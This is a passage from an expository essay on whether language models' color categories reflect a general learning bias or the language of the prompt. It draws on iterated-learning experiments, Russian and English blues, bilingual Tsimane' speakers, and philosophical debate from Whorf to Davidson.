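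Some models' color categories did not match those of English but were closer to those of other languages. Olmo's, for example, resembled those of Mayoruna, an Amazonian language in the World Color Survey. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may still have a general bias toward human-like categories. But some resemblance is easy to find when there are 110 languages to compare.

To check for memorization, the researchers added noise to the colors, too little for a person to notice, and got the same results. Exact recall of the chips' codes is therefore unlikely, especially since the models received values such as 0.73579176, which no ordinary table of color names contains. But a model that used the nearest color in a memorized table would also pass the noise check. When the researchers used CIELAB coordinates, even the four best models had trouble matching English color naming, so their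 knowledge of color names depends heavily on the notation.

### Passing invented words along a chain

Tests of English color naming cannot distinguish a learning bias from copying, because the models have read so much English. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore used iterated learning, in which each learner's answers become the next learner's examples, as in a game of telephone. Small preferences add up along the chain, so the long-run outcome depends on the learners rather than the starting vocabulary. For example, if learners who see vocabulary A switch to B 30% of the time, and those who see B switch to A 10% of the time, B will eventually make up 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75% of generations, whichever vocabulary came first.

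The experiment follows one with people by Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*. Their participants learned invented words from six example colors per word, then used the words to name all 330 colors. A random sample of those answers became the examples for the next person. The two experiments compare as follows:

| | People | Models |
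|---|---|---|
| Learners | 390 English speakers, one per generation | The same model in every generation |
| Invented words | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6, or 14 |
| Examples per word | 6 | 6 |
| Form of the colors | Colors on a screen | Mainly RGB values labeled "features" |
| Generations | 13 | Up to 13 |

Twenty of the 30 human chains began with randomly assigned words. By the fourth generation, their vocabularies were on average no further from those in the World Color Survey than the survey's languages are from each other. The match got worse when Xu and colleagues rotated the final vocabularies around the hue circle, so it can't be explained by how tidy the categories are alone.

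Imel and Zaslavsky ran chains with Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, all from 2024 or early 2025. Each line of examples in the prompt paired three numbers with a word such as *Tovo*, *Feglu* or *Narp*, and the prompt did not mention color. The model then labeled all the colors one by one, with the examples and its ten most recent answers in its context.

All four models' vocabularies became more efficient and more like human languages, mostly within about four generations, as in the human chains. Gemini's vocabularies covered the same range of complexity as human languages, while the other three models' vocabularies stayed at the simple end of that range. Gemini's chains scored higher than the human chains on efficiency and similarity to the survey's languages.

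The evidence for a learning bias is much stronger for Gemini than for the other models. Rotating Gemini's final vocabularies clearly made them less efficient and less like human languages, but the same test was inconclusive for the other models. The researchers also compared the models with a simple program that gives each color the label of the example with the nearest RGB value. With 14 words, Gemini did better than this program on every measure, but the other models' vocabularies resembled human languages less than the program's did.

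However, the 14-word task required models to use 84 examples at once. Before each round of naming, the researchers checked whether the model could correctly label the examples it had been given. Gemini passed this check only occasionally, and the other models never did. So their failure may reflect trouble handling the examples more than the lack of a bias. Smaller models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, did even worse. In 19 of their 20 chains, one word eventually covered every color.

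### Could the bias itself come from language?

Gemini cannot have copied the labels, because it had not been trained on *Tovo* as a color word. But it could have recognized the numbers as colors and used categories it had already learned. If four of the six examples of *Tovo* were greenish, Gemini might treat *Tovo* as a word for green and extend it to the other greens. Repeated over several generations, this would make a random vocabulary resemble a human one. A chain limited to a few words could not reproduce all the English categories, but if it merged neighboring ones, such as green and blue, its categories would be much like those of many languages in the survey.

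A further experiment by Imel and Zaslavsky makes this explanation more plausible. They had Gemini learn four invented words for circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini had trouble when each circle was given as a pair of numbers. The researchers attribute this to a lack of text connecting such numbers to the circles' appearance, whereas color values are common online. By the same reasoning, Gemini's success with RGB values probably depended on what it had already learned about color. When Gemini was given pictures of the circles instead, its categories became more compact over the generations. This suggests a general bias toward orderly categories, but the researchers did not test whether the categories were also efficient.

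The human experiment has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a general human bias from the effects of knowing English. As a check, nine English speakers named the colors with six English words. Their maps resembled each other more than they resembled the chains' final vocabularies, which suggests that the chains' participants had not simply applied English categories. But only four of the 20 random chains allowed six words, and the others could not have matched a six-word map closely even if English had influenced them.

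Networks that have never learned a human language provide the best evidence that a general bias is possible. Carlsson and colleagues ran chains of small networks that received colors as CIELAB coordinates. In each generation, a speaker network learned from the previous speaker's color names, then played a game in which it named colors for a listener network to identify. The resulting vocabularies were efficient and similar to human ones. Most of the three-word vocabularies resembled those of real three-word languages rather than the one the theory predicts.

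When the networks learned without playing the game, their vocabularies tended to be too simple, and about 6% had only one word. When they played the game without a chain of learners, their vocabularies were too complex. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) had also reported efficient vocabularies from networks that played a color game, but Carlsson and colleagues note that these did not always resemble human ones. Even networks that start with human categories can lose them. After Zhang and colleagues trained networks on English color names, the networks developed scattered categories when they played with a single partner and more compact ones when they played with many.

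Gemini's chains included no such game, yet its vocabularies did not become too simple. Gemini may learn from examples better than the small networks did, or it may have drawn on categories from real languages, which people developed by communicating.

The small networks also had an advantage over Gemini because their input was in CIELAB coordinates, which place colors that look alike to people close together. Gemini received RGB values, so it must have learned from its training data which colors look alike. It could not form human-like categories without that knowledge, even if it has a general bias toward efficient ones.

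### Why Russian and English still differ

A general learning bias can explain what languages have in common, such as compact categories and similar centers for red and yellow. But a model uses the same network for Russian and English, so a bias of the whole network applies to both and cannot by itself explain why the model names blues differently in each.

In the four-color example, splitting *blue* into light and dark adds half a bit of complexity and 0.14 bits of accuracy, and splitting *green* adds exactly the same amounts. A learner optimized only for efficiency would therefore not favor the Russian distinction over a split in *green*. Real colors are less symmetrical, so the full theory does predict which categories should appear first, but the predicted order is the same for all languages.

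Changing β does not solve the problem. A higher β in Russian would give a model finer categories in general, not specifically a second word for blue, and the model would have to learn from Russian text how finely Russian speakers name colors. Languages might also differ because their speakers need to talk about different colors, but Zaslavsky and colleagues assumed the same needs for every language and left the differences to later work. In the account by Baronchelli and colleagues, weak biases that all people share make languages similar, and each language's history adds its own constraints. A model can learn the results of that history only from its training data.

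### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest experiment would be to repeat the chains with instructions in Russian and in English, using the same invented words. The two sets of chains should end in similar vocabularies if they reflect only a general bias, but the Russian chains should separate light from dark blue more often if the model draws on the categories of the prompt language.

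Researchers could also swap the red and blue values in every color given to the model. The distances between the colors' RGB values would stay the same, so a learner that used only the numbers would group the chips as before. A model that recognized the numbers as colors would group the chips by their new colors, for example putting a chip that was originally blue with chips that now look orange or red. This test would show whether Gemini uses its knowledge of color, but not whether that knowledge comes from color words or from how alike colors look.

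An experiment that controlled the color descriptions a model reads would settle the question. Researchers could take one of the vocabularies Carlsson and colleagues generated that are efficient but unlike human ones, rewrite every color description in a training set to follow it, and train a model from scratch. The model would then learn invented color words over several rounds, each time from its output in the previous round. If its vocabularies became more like the one in its training text, it would have inherited the bias from that text. If they became more like those of human languages, which it had never read, the bias would be more general.

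Further training an existing model would not be enough, because the model would retain what it learned from real languages. The new model would also have to be large, since small ones tend to end up with a single word for every color. Researchers could measure the effect of memorized color-code tables by training another copy on ordinary text with all such tables removed and testing how much worse it names colors.

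## Do these results show that models have language-shaped, human-like concepts?

A model could learn the boundary between *siniy* and *goluboy* from Russian text without the two words affecting anything else it does with colors. Marjieh and colleagues considered whether GPT-4's color names support a stronger conclusion, that the language of the question changes how the model perceives color.

### From names to perception

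The argument has four steps:

1. GPT-4 received the same hex codes in Russian and in English.
2. It sorted them into different categories in the two languages.
3. The code alone therefore does not determine the category.
4. The language therefore changed how GPT-4 represents the colors.

The naming maps establish the first two steps. The third follows from them, although the list of color names changed along with the language, so the list may have caused the difference. The fourth does not follow, because GPT-4 may have a single representation of the blues and apply Russian or English names to it at the end. Similarly, a school's computer might store exam marks from 0 to 100 and report them to one university as letter grades and to another as pass or fail. Marks of 65 and 85 would get different letters but both count as a pass, even though both reports come from the same stored numbers.

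Marjieh and colleagues leave open whether the change is in perception or only in names. They cite the Russian blues experiment to support a change in perception. To support a change in names only, they cite research showing that vocabularies of different sizes can all divide the same perceptual space efficiently. That research is about people, so differences between human naming maps don't establish the fourth step either.

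The fourth step needs a judgment that can be made without naming colors, such as a similarity rating, but even that may involve names. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its English similarity ratings for colors, *blue* appeared in 49% of the explanations, *green* in 42% and *red* in 21%, along with more neutral terms such as *brightness* (36%) and *hue* (35%). In Russian, GPT-4 would have had to write *siniy* or *goluboy* for many of those blues. But an explanation need not describe how a model reached its rating, and GPT-4 may have used color names only because it had to explain the rating in words.

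### Three accounts of the naming results

GPT-4 may have learned each language's color categories along with its words. To predict the next word in Russian text about seas, eyes or uniforms, a model has to anticipate whether the writer will call something *siniy* or *goluboy*. Because the distinction matters in so many contexts, it could well become part of how the model represents blue things in general. Learning a second language also changed how the small models in *Double Trouble* represented English words, so a language can affect more than how a model represents that language's own vocabulary.

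The prompt language can affect even output that contains no words. When Hu and colleagues had image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E 3, produce landscapes, the pictures contained an average of 10.7 objects with Chinese prompts and 8.9 with English ones (*d* = 0.49). This fits the holistic style that psychologists attribute to East Asians, but pictures with Chinese captions may simply be busier than pictures with English ones. If models do inherit categories, their similarity judgments should change with the prompt language, and change most at boundaries that exist in only one of the languages.

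Alternatively, a model may have one set of concepts and several vocabularies. Storing the shared meaning of *blue*, *bleu* and *blau* only once would save some of a network's limited capacity. Shared concepts would explain why Claude gave the same RGB values for corresponding words and why GPT-4 overused turquoise in several languages. The model could still produce different naming maps, because each vocabulary can divide the shared concepts in its own way.

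The linguist William Croft holds much the same view of people. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, quote him as writing that languages' categories may vary but are "mapped onto a common conceptual space." If Croft is right, shared concepts would make a model more human-like, and similarity ratings should be the same in every language, even for colors that Russian and English name differently.

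The model may also be imitating the kind of speaker the prompt suggests, since its developers first train it to continue text as the writer would. This would explain why GPT-4's answers in English resembled its answers in Chinese when researchers told it to answer as a Chinese person.

However, describing a speaker in the prompt does not always have the same effect as using that speaker's language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares ways of prompting models for interpersonal advice across 600 questions and 12 languages. Answers written in character differed in style from answers written in the native language, and each method's effects varied substantially between models. An English prompt about a Russian may lead a model to draw on what English speakers write about Russians, which could differ from what Russians write themselves.

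The language of a prompt and its apparent author usually go together. Researchers could separate them by writing a Russian prompt from a British student of Russian, for example, or an English prompt from a native of Moscow. The invented numbers below show how much lower a model might rate the similarity of two blues when they have different Russian names than when they share one:

| Account | Russian prompt, Russian author | Russian prompt, British author | English prompt, Russian author | English prompt, British author |
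|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited categories | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| One set of concepts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Imitation | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

If the concepts are shared, the drop should be the same in all four cases, though it need not be zero, because the shared concepts might include a weak distinction between light and dark blue. A real model could easily show a mixture. A model can imitate Russian speakers only if it has learned where they divide the blues, so finding imitation would show that it applies the Russian categories selectively, not that it lacks them.

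### Bilingual people

A multilingual model resembles a bilingual person more than a monolingual one, and bilingual people's color categories shift. *Concepts Are Restructured During Language Contact* (Malik-Moraleda, Mahowald and colleagues, 2023) reports on a study of speakers of Tsimane', an Amazonian language of Bolivia. People who speak only Tsimane' use its two common words for greens and blues, *shandyes* and *yụshñus*, interchangeably. Bolivian Spanish separates green (*verde*), dark blue (*azul*) and light blue (*celeste*). The researchers tested 71 people who spoke only Tsimane', 30 who spoke only Spanish and 30 who spoke both. The bilinguals did the tasks in each language.

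In one task, participants pointed to all the chips, out of 84, that a word could describe. Let *P(c)* be the share of one word's choices that fell on chip *c*, and *Q(c)* the share for another word. The researchers measured the separation between the words as

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

The score is 0 if people chose the same chips equally often for both words. A chip that nobody chose for the second word would make the score infinite, so the researchers used 0.00001 in place of zero. Two words that each covered 20 chips equally and shared none would then score log₂(0.05/0.00001) ≈ 12.3.

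In another task, participants named the chips. The researchers used these names to calculate the average surprisal, which is roughly how uncertain a listener would still be about the chip after hearing its name. If the names carried no information, the average surprisal would be log₂ 84 ≈ 6.4 bits.

| Group | Separation of green and blue | Average surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' speakers | 0.10 | 5.16 |
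| Bilinguals, in Tsimane' | 1.18 | 4.42 |
| Bilinguals, in Spanish | 6.16 | 4.02 |
| Spanish speakers | 10.65 | 3.70 |

The bilinguals had begun to separate green from blue in Tsimane', although they started learning Spanish at about 12 and used Tsimane' about three-quarters of the time. They did not simply put Tsimane' labels on Spanish categories, because they did not carry the Spanish distinction between light and dark blue over into Tsimane'.

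Marjieh and colleagues and Niedermann and colleagues both compared GPT-4 with people who grew up with only one language. If a model's Russian color map fell halfway between those of Russian and English speakers, that comparison would count its differences from the Russian speakers' map as errors, even though a Russian-English bilingual might produce the same map.

Spanish may not be the only cause of the shift. All the bilinguals lived in San Borja, a town more industrialized than the Tsimane' communities, and Malik-Moraleda and colleagues acknowledge that life there may have made the bilinguals' color words more precise. The researchers describe a change in concepts, which need not affect how well people tell colors apart. Whether they are right depends on what a concept is. If a concept of green is just the range of colors someone calls green, the bilinguals' concepts changed, and GPT-4's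 change whenever the question switches from English to Russian. If a concept must also guide judgments that involve no words, neither result is enough to show that concepts changed.

Research on Lithuanian and Norwegian comes closer to meeting that stricter definition. Lithuanian separates light blue (*žydra*) from dark blue (*mėlyna*), while Norwegian has only *blå*. In *Active Language Modulates Color Perception in Bilinguals*, Sinkeviciute, Mayor and colleagues (2024) had Lithuanian-Norwegian bilinguals distinguish blues while doing a verbal task in one of the languages. The bilinguals were faster when the blues had different Lithuanian names, but only when the verbal task was in Lithuanian. Norwegian SciTech News' *Language affects how quickly we perceive shades of colour* reports that 106 people took part, including groups who spoke only one of the languages. In the master's thesis behind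 the article, Sinkeviciute (2021) reports that Lithuanians in Lithuania were also faster when the blues had different Lithuanian names, and that Norwegians were not.

The design is the closest human parallel to switching a model's prompt language, because the same people saw the same blues. But the result is hard to reconcile with the 2007 experiment on Russian speakers, in which rehearsing digits removed the advantage, apparently by keeping people from using color words. In this study, a verbal task in Lithuanian left the advantage in place, apparently by keeping Lithuanian active. The two tasks may have made different demands, but an explanation that fits either outcome needs an independent test.

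Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026) propose reinterpreting findings on linguistic relativity in terms of ad hoc cognition, the idea that people assemble concepts for the task at hand instead of retrieving fixed ones. If they are right, it may be better to ask how much the language in use affects the concept that a bilingual person or a model forms on a given occasion, instead of whether they have one set of concepts or two.

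### Color without sight

Like text-only models, people born blind have never seen a color, but they learn a good deal about color from others. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colors form a circle. GPT-4's similarity ratings reproduce much of the color wheel, so they are compatible with a human concept of color, though perhaps that of a person born blind.

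Vision seems to add to people's knowledge of color. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* cites a review of brain research that distinguishes two kinds of color knowledge. Blind and sighted people share the kind that comes from language, and people with visual experience also have the kind that comes from the senses.

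*Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* finds that people with and without red-green color blindness associate colors with emotions in very similar ways, whether they see the colors or only read their names.

In 2025, Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues published a comparison of color metaphors in people and GPT-3.5, a model trained only on text. According to Stanford University's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), more than 500 men with normal color vision and more than 150 colorblind men chose, from a dozen colors, those that best and least fitted words such as *shame*, *math* and the made-up *gricker*. GPT-3.5 answered each question more than 100 times.

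Around 20% to 40% of people in each group chose the same color for a given word, compared with 8% expected by chance. GPT-3.5 also chose colors consistently. Like people, it associated math with blue, but it chose green for *gricker*, while people most often chose gray. Overall, colorblind men agreed more with other men than with GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5 did worst when it had to use its associations in a new way. Asked for the opposite of *math*, people most often chose pink and the model purple. The model also had trouble with new metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy," according to USC Chan, a division of the University of Southern California. *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds* (Cognitive Science Society) reports that painters, who were also tested, gave the most perceptually rich interpretations.

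Nadler argues that models should excel at color metaphors if statistics alone are enough. But GPT-3.5's failures don't show that text lacks the necessary information, because a better model might extract more of it. Marjieh and colleagues therefore treat a model's performance as a lower bound on what text contains. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* finds that the newer GPT-4 rates how well 71 colors go with various concepts, and that its ratings correlate strongly with people's. However, the task did not require new metaphors or opposites, which were the more serious problem for GPT-3.5, so the result does not show that GPT-4 can handle them.

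The colorblind men are also an imperfect comparison for a text-only model. Guilbeault said in AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026) that colorblind people have emotions, hearing and some visual experience to draw on. They have also spent their lives talking with people who see the full range of colors. Any of these could explain why they agreed with the other men. People blind from birth would have been a closer match for GPT-3.5, although they too have bodies and other senses.

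### Does training on images help?

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked beyond color, at ratings of about 4,442 words. Some ratings concerned general features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. Others concerned how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or through actions with each part of the body. They tested two models trained only on text, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

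One study tested, for each model and feature, whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. It found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for general features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. Text alone evidently conveys general features, such as how pleasant a flower is, better than it conveys actions, such as how people handle one.

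Training on images may have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely related to vision. How closely a feature was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in that improvement, and for 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of visual training. When rating how much people experience things by sight, GPT-4 agreed with individuals better than they agreed with each other, while Gemini fell well short of that human level. GPT-4 also reached the human level for touch and for actions of the hand and arm, which pictures give less direct information about.

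The color similarity ratings give no sign that training on images improved GPT-4's color judgments. GPT-4's correlation with people's ratings was 0.15 higher than the other models' average for colors, but Marjieh and colleagues found gains of 0.16 for both musical pitch and taste, where images should help little. They attribute the improvement to richer text. A text-only model can therefore learn much about how colors relate to each other, and nobody has yet traced a gain in color judgments to a model's training on images.

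A model's concepts may also differ from people's in which members of a category are most typical. People consider a robin, for example, a more typical bird than a flightless one. Shani and colleagues compared more than 40 models with classic human ratings of 1,049 items in 34 everyday categories. Groups formed from the models' internal representations matched the human categories well above chance, but for most models the correlation with typicality ratings was below 0.2. A BERT model with 340 million parameters matched the categories as well as models 100 times larger, so size did not explain the match. The correlations come from representations of words out of context, so a model might judge typicality better if asked directly.

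### Whorf, Cassirer and Davidson

So far, the question has been how much a language affects concepts that we can still describe in another language, as we can describe Russian blues in English. Philosophers have also debated whether languages could embody ways of thinking so different that no one could translate between them.

In "Science and Linguistics" (1940), Whorf argued that people experience the world as a flux of impressions, which they organize largely through their language. He concluded that speakers of different languages may form different pictures of the same facts, unless someone can calibrate the languages against each other.

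The German philosopher Ernst Cassirer made a related claim in the language volume of *The Philosophy of Symbolic Forms* (1923). He argued that naming helps to form objects by gathering many passing impressions under one heading, rather than labeling objects that people have already picked out. In a later volume, he discussed a patient who had lost the use of color names after a brain injury. The patient could match a color to a nearly identical one but would not group different reds together. Cassirer took this as a sign that grouping colors depends on the same capacity as naming them.

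In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Donald Davidson argued against the idea of radically different conceptual schemes. He noted that Whorf claimed the Hopi language contains a metaphysics alien to English, yet Whorf explained that metaphysics in English. Davidson argued that we can say two points of view differ only if we can plot them on a common system of coordinates, and if we can do that, they can be compared. He also argued that if we could translate nothing of what someone said, we would have no reason to think it was a language at all. If translation fails only in places, we rely on many shared beliefs to make sense of what the other person says, and nothing then forces us to say that they have different concepts instead of different opinions.

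The Munsell grid is almost literally a common coordinate system. Anyone can point to the chips that Greek speakers call *ble*, so the Greek and English categories are not incommensurable. Researchers can even express in bits the information lost when a translator turns *sky blue* into Himba *burou*. But Davidson's objection does not refute the more modest claim, because speakers of Greek and English could still judge the same two blues differently.

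Multilingual models might seem to support Davidson. A single network translates between dozens of languages, and researchers can copy its internal state for *book* from a prompt in one language into a prompt in another. If each language had a conceptual scheme closed to the others, it would be surprising that one network could learn them all and use parts of one in another.

There is a good case that models' success at translation adds little to the dispute. Bilingual people had already shown that one mind can handle very different languages, and Whorf did not deny that people translate. Models also learn from text that includes many human translations, so their success partly reproduces the translators' success. A fluent translation can still omit what Whorf cared about, as when Claude gives *blue* and *ble* the same RGB values. To find out whether a translation has omitted it, researchers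 need to ask people who speak the languages.

A model's failures are no better as evidence. Claude probably has trouble with Himba because there is too little Himba text, and that shortage would cause the same trouble even if Himba speakers divided colors exactly as English speakers do. Davidson's argument is about interpreting speakers who have beliefs about a world they share with their interpreters. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so their translations cannot be a neutral test of it. Cassirer's claim is about how people turn experience into a world of objects, but a text-only model starts from descriptions by people who have already done this.

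Davidson also did not conclude that everyone shares one conceptual scheme. He argued that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same. Someone who accepts his argument can still ask whether a model's ratings of two blues change with the prompt language, but if they don't change, should be wary of saying that this reveals a single scheme behind all languages.
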